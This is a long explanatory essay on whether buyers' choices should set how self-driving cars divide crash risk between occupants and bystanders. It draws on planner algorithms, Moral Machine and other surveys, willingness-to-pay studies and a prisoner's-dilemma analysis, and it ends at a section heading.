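# Can Consumer Markets Set the Ethics of Autonomous Machines?

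## What is an ethical setting, and what would it mean for a market to set it?

An autonomous machine acts without a person directing each movement. The best-known example is the self-driving car, whose software steers, brakes and chooses a speed. Each of those choices affects the risk of harm to the passengers and to other people. A car that keeps well clear of an oncoming lorry, for example, may have to pass closer to a cyclist. The machine's ethical setting is the part of its design that determines how much harm or risk to one person it allows in order to spare another.

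Carmakers compete on price, comfort and crash protection, and the same competition might determine the ethical setting. Makers would offer cars that divide risk in different ways, and sales would show which division buyers want. But many of the people at risk are bystanders, meaning anyone who did not buy or choose a machine but is exposed to its risk, such as a pedestrian or a person in another car.

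### How a planner weighs one person's risk against another's

The planner is the software that picks a car's path. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published one with open code in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. It generates many possible paths from the car's current position. For each path, it then estimates a risk for every nearby road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will move. The harm comes from a formula fitted to American crash records, which uses mass, speed and angle of impact, distinguishes people inside vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists, and leaves out age and gender. The planner combines these risks with travel time and comfort into one score per path. The car follows the path with the lowest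 score for a moment, and then the planner repeats the calculation.

Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, wrote the core of such a calculation as a sum. For a possible path X,

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

Here x ranges over the possible outcomes, P(x | X) is the probability of an outcome if the car takes path X, and s(x) is a number for its severity. Although estimating the probabilities is the harder engineering problem, choosing s is the harder moral one, because somebody has to rate death, injury and property damage on a single scale months or years before the crash.

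Designers at Google were working with numbers of this kind by 2012. *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle* (Teller and Lombrozo, 2014), a patent granted to the company, describes a car that weighs whether to move, for instance into another lane, to get a better view of a traffic light. It multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability and adds up the results. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, reproduces the patent's sample magnitudes of 100,000 for hitting a pedestrian who runs into the road and 20,000 for being hit by an oncoming vehicle. Goodall cautions that these are examples and may not match anything in use. A car with those numbers would accept up to five times as much probability of being hit to avoid a given probability of hitting the pedestrian. That ratio may partly reflect how badly each crash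 injures people and partly whose injury it is, but a single number does not separate the two.

An invented case does separate them. Suppose a car passing a cyclist on a narrow road can make one of two manoeuvres. Manoeuvre A carries a 2% risk of serious injury for the car's occupant and a 5% risk for the cyclist. Manoeuvre B carries a 4% risk for the occupant and a 2% risk for the cyclist. The injury is the same in every case, so severity doesn't affect the comparison. Real driving risks are far smaller, but these numbers make the arithmetic easy.

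| | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total with equal weights | Total with the occupant counted double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre A | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Manoeuvre B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 |

The planner picks the manoeuvre with the lower total, which is B when the weights are equal. Let w be the weight on the occupant's risk. A then totals 2w + 5 and B totals 4w + 2, so A has the lower total once w is greater than 1.5. If one engineer sets w to 1.4 and another sets it to 1.6, their cars will treat this cyclist differently, even with identical sensors and predictions. A car with w at 1 is harm-minimising, meaning it is designed to minimise total harm, counting passengers and others equally. A car with a high w is occupant-protecting, meaning it gives its passengers' safety more weight than other people's.

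The weight w works as an ethical setting even if nobody calls it one. A designer who adds the two risks together without thinking about it has set w to 1, and one who leaves the cyclist out of the sum has set it to 0, so that the car always picks A. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) likewise say that manufacturers may build in one approach to risk or another "either consciously or unconsciously".

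Simulations suggest that the choice matters for people outside the car. Geisslinger's team ran three planners through 2,000 scenarios: a "selfish" one that counted only the car's own risk, an "ethical" one that also counted everyone else's, and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the hundred highest risk values for each group, the car's risk was about the same under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, while other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less. The evidence is weaker for injury, because the two planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car in the simulated collisions. The team attributes this to imprecise risk estimates and the small number of accidents.

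A more recent planner, described in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), has three selectable settings: egoistic (only the car's own risk counts), altruistic (only other people's risk counts) and collective (the average of the two). At one simulated T-junction, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while under the other two settings it stopped and waited. Across 683 scenarios, moving from egoistic to collective raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how well the others could predict the car's path. The altruistic setting produced the highest total risk because it put so much risk on the car itself. The simulated traffic did not react to the car, and the researchers assigned the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, so the percentages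 may not carry over to real streets.

### Dilemmas and ordinary driving

Public discussion of these cars has mostly been about a rarer kind of event, the dilemma. In the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a version for cars, a child runs into the road at the mouth of a tunnel, and the car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel wall and kill its occupant. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report by an expert group that advised the European Commission, defines a dilemma as a critical situation in which the car will inevitably harm at least one person or group and its behaviour determines which.

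Many engineers think such cases are too rare to matter. Goodall responds to critics who say that the trolley problem allows only two options, assumes certain outcomes and perfect knowledge, and describes something hardly any driver remembers facing. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, reports another objection, that a car could neither reliably detect such a situation nor control its response. The review also cites a 2021 study of manufacturers' documents that found no mention of trolley problems, though firms including General Motors and Nvidia did write about "edge cases".

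Hölzer (2025), who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, points out in *Enter Technico* that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age or always count how many people are present. Swerving also causes reactions from other road users that no software can foresee. Hölzer concludes that a car facing a crash should brake by default and not swerve until engineers can manage those uncertainties.

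Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) argue in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* that rare events do happen once millions of cars are on the road, and that the program needs some rule for them in any case. This is a fair point, but the ethical setting is still a minor matter that affects very few people.

Ordinary driving gives a better reason to take the setting seriously. How far a car keeps from the edge of its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows the vehicle ahead all carry some chance of a crash. Human drivers make these choices instinctively and inconsistently. Goodall argues that once the choices are written into software, any imbalance in risk becomes a matching imbalance in actual crashes. In an example from another patent, a car in the middle lane of a motorway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, and it shifts towards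 the small car because a crash on that side would do less damage overall. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, though nobody involved agreed to this transfer of risk.

A rule about braking doesn't settle the ethical question, because it covers the last second before an impact and leaves open how much space the car gave a cyclist a minute earlier. Krügel and Uhl showed 1,807 people in Germany a self-driving car travelling between two other road users and let them move it left or right. The middle position made a collision least likely, and any other position shifted risk from one road user to the other. Staying in the middle is also a choice, since it gives a car with five people the same clearance as a car with one. Hölzer accepts part of this argument, noting that a system tuned to reduce the number of crashes could still shift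 danger from occupants to vulnerable road users.

The Commission's experts treated dilemmas as "a limit case of risk management", partly because it is hard to say when routine driving becomes a dilemma. In their example, cyclists suffer a larger share of road deaths than their time on the road would predict. Policymakers might then require cars to slow down near cyclists or leave them more space, as long as the total harm to other road users does not rise.

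### Who could decide

Bonnefon and colleagues name three groups that could decide how a car handles such choices: the consumers who buy it, the manufacturers that program it and the government that may regulate both. Tolksdorf and colleagues say the task currently falls mainly on the designer. But the state already plays a part. Geisslinger and colleagues observe that speed limits and rules on safe following distances implicitly limit how much risk traffic may impose. They leave the weights in their own planner open and want a social consensus among all road users to set them, though they allow that different countries or individuals may want different weights.

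Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, sorts the possible arrangements into three:

- A personal ethics setting, under which the owner or user chooses the ethical setting. Bracanović assumes that most people would choose to protect themselves, though nothing in the arrangement forces them to.
- A mandatory ethics setting, under which the law requires one ethical setting for every machine of a kind. Its best-known advocates, Gogoll and Müller, would have it minimise harm for everyone affected.
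- No ethics setting, under which the car has no programmed rule for choosing one human life over another.

Bracanović defends the last of these, arguing that both of the others sacrifice people who never consented to it. Bracanović concedes that a mandatory setting would save more lives, but holds that this moral damage outweighs the extra lives saved. The proposal makes sense for dilemmas, where a car can lack any instruction to trade the passenger for the child. It is much harder to apply to lane position and following distance. The car passing the cyclist has to perform manoeuvre A or B, and a planner with no explicit w still produces one of them, using a weight that nobody has examined.

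A market could determine the ethical setting in two ways. Makers could sell cars with an adjustable setting, which is the simplest form of the personal arrangement. Or each maker could fix its own setting at the factory, and buyers could choose between brands.

### Two claims about markets

Support for leaving the ethical setting to buyers can rest on either of two claims. The discovery claim is that competition would reveal which trade-offs people accept, much as it reveals how much they care about legroom. The legitimacy claim is that people, including those who came off worse, would have good reason to accept the market's division of risk. The two need separate defences because someone can believe the first and reject the second. Cyclists would still have a complaint even if sales figures measured quite accurately what motorists will pay to move danger onto them.

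The discovery claim relies on revealed preference, which is what an observer infers about people's values from their actual choices, usually purchases. Stated preference is what people say in a survey that they value or would choose. The Germans who slid the car across the screen were stating a preference. On average they moved it towards the vehicle with fewer people inside, even when they had to imagine themselves aboard, but the choice had no real consequences for them. A purchase costs money, which is the usual reason for trusting it more. But it may show what people want for themselves rather than what they think everyone should have. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's respondents approved of harm-minimising cars for everyone but preferred occupant-protecting ones for themselves. This pattern is typical of a social dilemma, a situation in which each person gains by a choice that leaves everyone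 worse off when all make it.

Both claims depend on four conditions. The first is competition between several products that differ in their ethical setting. If all makers use the same weight, or one company runs every driverless taxi in a city, a purchase carries no information about the weight and gives the customer no say over it. The Commission's experts raised a similar concern about consent to data collection, and suggested rules to prevent any provider from being the only one operating in a zone.

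Buyers also have to know what they are getting. Goodall warned in 2014 that a manufacturer has an incentive to protect its own customers first and could hide that priority inside a complicated neural network, where only an analysis of long-term crash trends would uncover it. A buyer who cannot tell a car with w at 1.4 from one with w at 1.6 expresses no view about the difference by choosing one of them.

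There must also be no large external costs, meaning harm from a purchase that falls on people other than the buyer and is not in the price. In *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan imagine a case, quoted by Bracanović, in which two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80% of road deaths. For every hundred deaths before, twenty remain with either car. With the first company's cars, ten of those killed are passengers and ten are pedestrians, while with the second's, two are passengers and eighteen are pedestrians. They predict that consumers would flock to the second company. This is a forecast about invented companies, but it illustrates the incentive to protect passengers at the expense of pedestrians. In the cyclist example, switching from B to A reduces the occupant's risk by two percentage points and raises the cyclist's by three, and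 only the occupant is a customer. This condition is unusually hard for an ethical setting to meet, because the setting's function is to move risk between buyers and other people. Something such as liability, insurance or a tax would have to put the harm back into the price.

Finally, the distribution of buying power has to be acceptable. Markets measure willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to get something, which depends on how much money the person has. Two people who value their safety equally will offer different amounts for it if one is rich and the other poor, so prices are a skewed measure of what people accept, apart from whether the outcome is fair. The losses may also fall unevenly. Goodall describes software that keeps a longer distance behind vehicles that do more damage in a collision, which tend to be heavier. Over time that could mean more crashes with smaller,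 cheaper cars, and if their owners mostly have low incomes, the people least able to buy a different setting would bear more of the risk.

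## What do people say these machines should do, and what do they say they would buy?

In the second half of 2015, before anyone could buy a self-driving car, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys on how such a car should handle a crash that is bound to kill someone. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each 25 cents. Some questions were about what would be right and others about what the respondent would buy. Sales figures cannot separate the two, so surveys are useful here despite their faults.

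### What the car should do

In the first survey, 76% of the 182 respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated how makers should program the cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths). The median answer was 85, but the median for how they expected real cars to be programmed was 70.

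Another 451 people saw versions in which sacrificing the passenger would save from one to a hundred pedestrians. Approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number of lives saved. The low figure suggests that few people think a passenger should die whenever a pedestrian is in danger. It isn't evidence against harm-minimising cars, because with one life on each side the total harm is the same whatever the car does.

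*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put dilemmas like these to millions of people through a website that opened in June 2016. The site shows a car that cannot stop in time and can either stay on course or swerve. Each outcome kills one to five characters, and the user clicks on the outcome that seems better. The 20 possible characters include a baby, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 dilemmas, and the published results cover 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

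Nine features vary across the dilemmas, several of them at once. The researchers therefore used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature counts when others are changing too. The result for each feature is a difference between two probabilities. For age it is 0.49, which means that users spared young characters about 75 times in a hundred and old ones about 25. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list all nine:

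| Users preferred to spare | Difference in probability |
|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| Law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| High social status over low | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Whoever is safe if the car stays on course | 0.06 |

Only the choice between pedestrians and passengers concerns how to divide risk between a car's user and a bystander. Respondents slightly favored the pedestrians, by about 55% to 45%. They answered as onlookers, since nobody asked them to imagine owning the car.

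Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their users' answers. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster consists mainly of Latin America and places with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Users in individualistic cultures put more weight on the number of lives. Users in countries with greater economic inequality treated characters of high and low status more unequally, and those in countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. The slight preference for pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three clusters.

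These users chose to visit the site, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues describe them as similar to the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are likely to adopt driverless cars early. They may therefore be a fair sample for predicting early sales but a poor one for learning what everyone exposed to the cars would accept.

### Forced choices

Moral Machine users who had to choose between killing a man and killing a woman could not say that sex should not matter. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people seem to favor discrimination. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how makers should program the cars, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of those given only two options, 87.7% chose to save women over men, while 97.9% of those given the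 third option chose equal treatment.

The third option had an unfair advantage, because it was the only one that did not mention killing. In a follow-up with 843 Americans, Bigman and Gray reworded it, so that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. The figures for age and number of lives, which Paulo and colleagues reproduce, show how much the wording mattered:

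| Answer | Two options only | "Treat equally" added | Reworded third option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save children over the elderly | 96.1% | 22.2% | 38.8% |
| Treat children and the elderly equally | – | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| Save more people over fewer | 99.6% | 60.0% | 81.6% |
| Treat larger and smaller groups equally | – | 39.7% | 17.9% |

Even after the rewording, most people wanted the car to ignore age, and 92.6% wanted it to ignore gender. Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

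In a reply published alongside the criticism, Awad and colleagues pointed out that users who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it in their choices, and that age would then have had no effect on the results. They also released new data from sliders that users could set after the 13 dilemmas, one for each of the nine features, with the midpoint standing for equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who did this, the strong preferences for people over pets, more lives, the young and the law-abiding remained. The preference for high status did not, and the most common position for that slider was the middle. The sliders were also flawed because their starting positions reflected each user's earlier choices, and Paulo and colleagues suspect that some people did not want to contradict themselves.

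Paulo and colleagues add that nobody knows what respondents meant by equality. A car could treat people equally by ignoring their personal features or by choosing at random. A car that chose at random would kill the larger group about half the time, and almost nobody wants a car that saves fewer people.

The two methods give similar results when passengers are weighed against pedestrians. Equal treatment was the most common answer in Bigman and Gray's main study and the most common slider position on the Moral Machine. People who answer as onlookers mostly want a car that gives its occupants no special weight, which corresponds to a w of about 1.

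The dispute also affects the claim that competition would reveal people's values, because a purchase is a forced choice too. If every car on sale favoured one group or another, no one could tell from sales that buyers wanted a car that favoured nobody.

### What people say they would buy

In their third survey, Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people to imagine themselves in the car, in some cases with a family member. Even with a relative aboard, respondents rated sacrificing the passengers as more moral than not (95% confidence interval 54 to 66 on a 100-point scale). They then rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protects its occupants, even if it would kill ten or twenty pedestrians, and 19 for a car that minimises harm but would sacrifice the respondent and the relative.

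The 76% who approved of sacrificing the passenger can't be compared directly with the 19, because the first is a share of people, the second is a point on a scale, and they come from different surveys. The fourth survey allows a better comparison. Its 267 respondents divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, based on how moral each way was, how comfortable they would be with other people's cars working that way, and how likely they were to buy such a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for buying.

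The drop is real, but 33 points is hardly a rejection. Martin and colleagues (2017), in a commentary on the surveys, describe a choice between three programs: one that minimises harm, one that protects passengers and one that picks at random. An even split would give each program about 33 points.

The last two surveys covered regulation. In one, 376 people rated their support for legally requiring the sacrifice, and the average stayed below the midpoint in every scenario. In the other, 393 people rated how likely they would be to buy a car. The median was 59 if the government did not regulate the cars and 21 if it required them to minimise deaths. Bonnefon and colleagues interpreted the overall pattern as a social dilemma, but warned that the gap reflected opinion on a very new issue and was "not guaranteed to persist".

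It was still there a few years later. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, put a similar question to about a thousand Americans whose make-up roughly matched the population. Some of them said how makers should program such cars in general, and the others said how they wanted a car for their own use to work. The second group was more likely to put passengers ahead of pedestrians. Gill tried several ways of closing the gap:

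- telling people that most others had chosen to protect pedestrians or to give nobody priority;
- making "no priority" the default, which the buyer could change;
- saying that the buyer's choice would be visible to other people.

None of these made a difference, and people who imagined renting the car answered like those who imagined buying it.

Gill also analysed the 24% of respondents who were keenest to buy. They tended to be younger and male, and they showed no gap, because they favoured passengers both in their own cars and in everyone else's. If such people are the first customers, makers that use early sales to decide what to build will see a stronger demand for passenger protection than the public as a whole would express.

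### Putting a price on the setting

None of these respondents had to give up anything to get the car they preferred. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) added prices in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*. They questioned 186 people in Britain and 346 in Japan about three kinds of car: one that always saves the greater number, one that always saves its occupants and one that always saves pedestrians.

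When no prices were given, the gap between what people said cars should do and what they would choose for themselves was fairly small. In Britain, 55.3% said that all cars should save the greater number, and 45.7% would choose that program for themselves. In Japan, 54.6% wanted all cars to save pedestrians, and 56.9% would buy such a car. Takaguchi and colleagues consider this consistent with the Moral Machine's results for its Eastern cluster. That is doubtful, since Awad and colleagues found the preference for pedestrians equally weak in every cluster.

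Respondents then chose repeatedly between two cars with different programs and prices, which ranged from £15,000 to £23,000. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much the differences between programs were worth to respondents. A car that saves the greater number was worth about £3,170 more to the average British respondent than one that saves its occupants, and about £6,470 more to the average Japanese respondent. A car that saves pedestrians was worth about £10,700 less than one that saves the greater number in Britain, but £4,180 more in Japan.

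On average, neither group would pay extra for an occupant-protecting car. This is the best survey evidence against the idea that such cars must win in the market, but it has weaknesses. The largest price difference offered to respondents was £8,000, so the British figure of £10,700 is extrapolated from the statistical model. Respondents also made the priced choices right after saying what all cars should do, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

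An average is also a poor guide to what carmakers would sell. An estimated 65 of the 186 British respondents and 105 of the 346 Japanese respondents favored the occupant-protecting car. A carmaker can build a profitable model for a third of the public, even if the majority could outvote them in an election.

By contrast, according to Takaguchi and colleagues, a 2021 survey of 580 people in China by Liu and Liu found no moral preference between saving the most people and saving the occupants, but found that people were willing to pay more for the car that saved its occupants. The evidence on willingness to pay is therefore mixed and depends heavily on the country and the questions asked.

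### Imagining a different place on the road

Takaguchi and colleagues also asked people to imagine that a young member of their family would often be in the car, or would often be a pedestrian. The answers moved a long way:

| Would choose to buy | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Occupant-protecting car, no family mentioned | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Occupant-protecting car, relative often a passenger | 57% | 40.2% |
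| Pedestrian-protecting car, no family mentioned | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Pedestrian-protecting car, relative often a pedestrian | 50% | 74.3% |

A single sentence more than doubled demand for the car that protects its occupants in both countries. Real buyers will have children who both ride in the car and walk to school, and their choice may depend on whether they are thinking of those children as passengers or as pedestrians. An advertisement could easily remind them of either.

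The role people imagine themselves in also affects their moral judgements, apart from what they would buy. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) assigned 325 people in Germany to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car could kill either its one passenger or a group of one, two, five or ten pedestrians. Those answering as passengers were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those answering as pedestrians were the most willing. But people in all three roles became more willing as the number of pedestrians grew, and across the experiments even those answering as passengers tended to accept the sacrifice when it would save many lives.

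If the gap arises because people know whether they would be in the car or on the road, it should narrow when they don't know. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people should choose fair principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. In the economist John Harsanyi's simpler version, a person has an equal chance of being anyone affected. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) applied this version to self-driving cars in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*. The participant is equally likely to be any of ten people, one in the car and nine on the road. The chance of dying is 1 in 10 if the car swerves and 9 in 10 if it stays on course, so even an entirely selfish person should want it to swerve.

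Participants who first worked through a case like this later made more harm-minimising choices, including on the policy for driverless cars. Martin, Kusev and colleagues object in *Moral Decision Making* (2021) that the exercise encouraged selfishness rather than fairness, because the instructions told people to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective". The objection applies more to the exercise than to the later choices, which Huang and colleagues report depended on impartial thinking and not on probabilistic reasoning or on perspective-taking in general.

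*Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance* (Bruno, Spoto and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Martin, Kusev and Van Schaik in which participants were as likely to be the passenger as a pedestrian, which removed the selfish reason to side with the larger group. These participants still chose the harm-minimising car more often than those who saw only the passenger's side, and their moral judgement and willingness to buy came closer together. In their own studies in Italy, Bruno and colleagues found that telling people their role made them less willing to minimise harm, though the order in which they learned the facts also mattered.

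These experiments help explain the gap, but they don't show how a market could close it, because customers know who will be riding in the car they buy.

### Small risks in place of certain deaths

Nearly all of these scenarios end in certain death for one side or the other, whereas a real car distributes small risks of harm. The main test of whether this matters is the German survey by Krügel and Uhl, in which people positioned a car between two other road users. The researchers told participants that a collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, so people who imagined themselves aboard and moved the car out of the middle were accepting extra danger for the sake of others.

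They moved the car about as far as people who were shown an empty car, but the shifts were small. Each increase of one in the ratio of passengers between the two vehicles moved the car about two steps on a 99-step scale. Misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation, because when the researchers invited some participants back and asked where the passenger would be safest, 51 people placed the car almost exactly in the middle on average.

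Krügel and Uhl conclude that the social dilemma may lessen when people think about risk. They compare it to rescuing a child from a burning building, which people are more willing to do if they have some chance of surviving. The comparison is plausible, but Krügel and Uhl didn't only replace the certain death in earlier surveys with a small risk. They also asked people where the car should drive rather than which car they would buy, so the results don't show whether the same people would have paid for a car that behaved this way. Only 1,807 of the 4,104 people who started the survey passed its comprehension checks, so a sample that represented Germany at the start may not have done so by the end.

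Buyers may not think in terms of small risks. In Gill's survey, 1,006 people divided 100 points among ten challenges for driverless cars according to how important it was to solve each before they would adopt such a car. The dilemma between passenger and pedestrian received the most points, averaging 13.8, ahead of bad weather (12.1) and recognising objects (11.4). An even split would have given each challenge 10, so the lead is modest. Gill explained all the challenges beforehand, which probably made a rare event more prominent to respondents than it would be to an ordinary shopper.

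Still, people who gave the dilemma more points were less interested in buying, and none of the other nine challenges helped predict interest in this way. Gill's explanation is that people judge frightening outcomes by how bad they are and largely ignore how unlikely they are. If so, buyers might choose a car for what it would do in a crash they will almost certainly never have, and pay little attention to how much room it gives cyclists every day. Sales would then be very weak evidence about the part of the ethical setting that affects the most people.

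### From answers to purchases

People may answer surveys in ways that make them look good. Mayer and colleagues tested for this with indirect questioning, meant to remove that pressure, and found no sign that people were exaggerating their willingness to sacrifice themselves. Experiments in virtual reality point in a similar direction, although the participants were in no real danger. Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017), in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, found that people driving a simulated car mostly tried to cause the least harm overall. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, likewise reported a "surprisingly high" willingness to die for others. Both teams worked in Osnabrück, and Takaguchi and colleagues list 189 participants for each study, so the two may not be independent.

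People who sincerely approve of sacrificing one person for several may also be less impartial than they seem. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane and colleagues, 2015) compared people's answers to such dilemmas with their views on matters such as giving a large part of one's income to charity. Those more willing to sacrifice one person for several were no more impartial about their own money or comfort. The 76% who approved of sacrificing the passenger may have been judging only that fewer strangers should die, in which case it would be no surprise if many of them declined to buy the car.

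People are also poor at predicting their own purchases of unfamiliar products, which makes their answers about buying less reliable. Gill cites research in which consumers say they intend to buy something new, then get "cold feet" as the purchase approaches and they think about the practical risks. That could make buyers more protective of themselves than they said they would be. Or they might choose a car on price, range and comfort and ignore its ethical setting altogether. A survey that describes two cars only by their ethical settings, or by setting and price, cannot show which would happen.

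The answers described here came from people imagining a product, although some people now ride in driverless taxis. Even the priced choices in Britain and Japan date from 2021 and early 2022, so we can't tell from them whether the gap persists among people who have ridden in driverless cars. It might shrink if a few hundred uneventful trips make the fatal dilemma seem remote, but it might equally persist, since people in Gill's survey who imagined renting a car wanted as much protection as those who imagined owning one.

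## What would competition produce if every buyer chose for themselves?

Surveys leave it unclear which car people would buy. Game theorists instead make an assumption about what buyers want and work out what happens when everyone acts on it. Gogoll and Müller took this approach to self-driving cars in 2017 and argued that owners who may choose their own ethical setting will end up in a prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does. But if both inform, both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

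### Why each owner would pick protection

The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone in traffic may one day be the person a car saves or the person it sacrifices.
2. If every car minimised harm, fewer people would die, so each person's own risk would be lower.
3. An owner can lower that risk further by switching to a protective setting, whatever other owners have chosen.
4. Some owners would do this from the start. Others would begin with a harm-minimising setting, realise that selfish owners were taking advantage of them, and switch.
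5. The result is a world in which, in words that Bracanović quotes from Gogoll and Müller, "nobody is ready to sacrifice themselves for the greater number", and more people die on the roads.

Gogoll and Müller conclude that only the state can prevent this, by binding all manufacturers to a harm-minimising setting.

Pan (2022) summarises an example in *Autonomous cars*, a set of seminar slides, with three people in two cars. A mandatory setting leads to 1 expected death and selfish settings to 1.5. The figures fit a crash between a car holding two people and a car holding one, in which everyone in one of the cars must die. The mandatory setting minimises harm, so it always sacrifices the person travelling alone. If both cars are selfish and each is equally likely to save its occupants, the crash kills one person half the time and two people the other half. The average chance of dying is therefore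 one in three under the mandatory setting and one in two under selfish settings.

This assumes that each person is equally likely to be in either car. Suppose Johanna, the driver in the example, always travels alone and the other two always share. The rule would then kill her every time, while selfish settings would give her an even chance of surviving. People who usually drive alone could therefore lose from a harm-minimising rule, even though it reduces deaths overall. Bracanović objects that a mandatory setting sacrifices people without their consent, and this objection is strongest for someone like Johanna, who has no selfish reason to agree to the rule.

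A larger invented case removes this complication. Every owner travels alone, and each car has the same small chance of one emergency in which it must either lose its occupant or kill three other owners. Counting that small chance as one unit, an owner's risk of death is:

| | All other cars minimise harm | All other cars protect their occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's car minimises harm | 1 | 4 |
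| Owner's car protects its occupant | 0 | 3 |

If all cars minimise harm, an owner's only danger is their own car, so their risk is 1. If all cars protect their occupants, each owner's risk is 3, because each emergency kills three other owners and there are as many possible emergencies as owners. An owner whose car is the only one that protects its occupants faces no risk, while an owner whose car is the only one that minimises harm faces a risk of 4, with 3 from other cars and 1 from their own.

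In both columns, protection lowers the owner's risk by 1. Game theorists call such a choice dominant, because it is better for the person making it whatever anyone else does. It also adds 3 to other people's risk, but that is spread over so many owners that none of them would notice. If a share q of cars protect their occupants, the average risk is 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q, which rises from 1 to 3 as more owners make the choice that is best for them.

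In *Etične in politične dileme programiranja samovoznih avtomobilov za odločanje o neizogibni škodi*, a Slovenian paper on the ethics and politics of programming these cars, Klampfer (2022) ranks the four outcomes in the same order but calls the situation a coordination problem. The difference matters for the remedy, because in a coordination problem, such as which side of the road to drive on, people want to do what others do, so a convention keeps itself going once it exists. But each owner would have a reason to break an agreement to minimise harm.

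### Buyers who care about strangers

The owners in the table care only about themselves. Suppose a buyer gives each stranger's life a fraction a of the weight they give their own. A harm-minimising car adds 1 unit of harm to the buyer and spares others 3, so the buyer prefers it when 3a is greater than 1. Anyone who gives a stranger's life more than a third of the weight of their own would therefore choose this car even if no law required it.

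The threshold depends on how many people the sacrifice saves. With ten people in danger, a buyer need only value each person's safety at a tenth of their own. In the earlier case of the car passing a cyclist, the manoeuvre that better protected the occupant lowered the occupant's risk by two percentage points and raised the cyclist's by three, so a buyer would have to value the cyclist's safety at more than two-thirds of their own to reject it. Buyers therefore need more concern for others to choose unselfishly in ordinary driving than in the dramatic cases, though each selfish choice in ordinary driving also does less harm.

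Many people may care enough about others to give up their own life to save three. Klampfer cites a virtual-reality experiment by Bergmann and colleagues, in which participants were willing to die to save two people in 52% of trials, three in 57%, four in 63%, and five or more in about 70%. Klampfer infers that between half and two-thirds of buyers might voluntarily choose harm-minimising cars, but admits that such answers do not translate directly into purchases.

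If 57% of owners protected themselves in the invented case, the average risk would be about 1.9, between the best result of 1 and the worst of 3. But the market would reward selfishness, because the owners who protected themselves would face a risk of about 1.3, little more than half the risk of about 2.3 that the others would face.

Gogoll and Müller expect the considerate owners to give up at this point, but that doesn't follow from the numbers. If someone chose a harm-minimising car because three lives matter more than one, that reason still holds when other owners are selfish, since the car would still save three people. Such an owner would switch only if their generosity depended on other people returning it. Many people's generosity may well depend on that, but this is a psychological claim that needs its own evidence. Without it, the argument shows only that selfish buyers would produce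 too much protection, and that a mix of selfish and considerate buyers would produce a smaller excess.

### People with no choice to make

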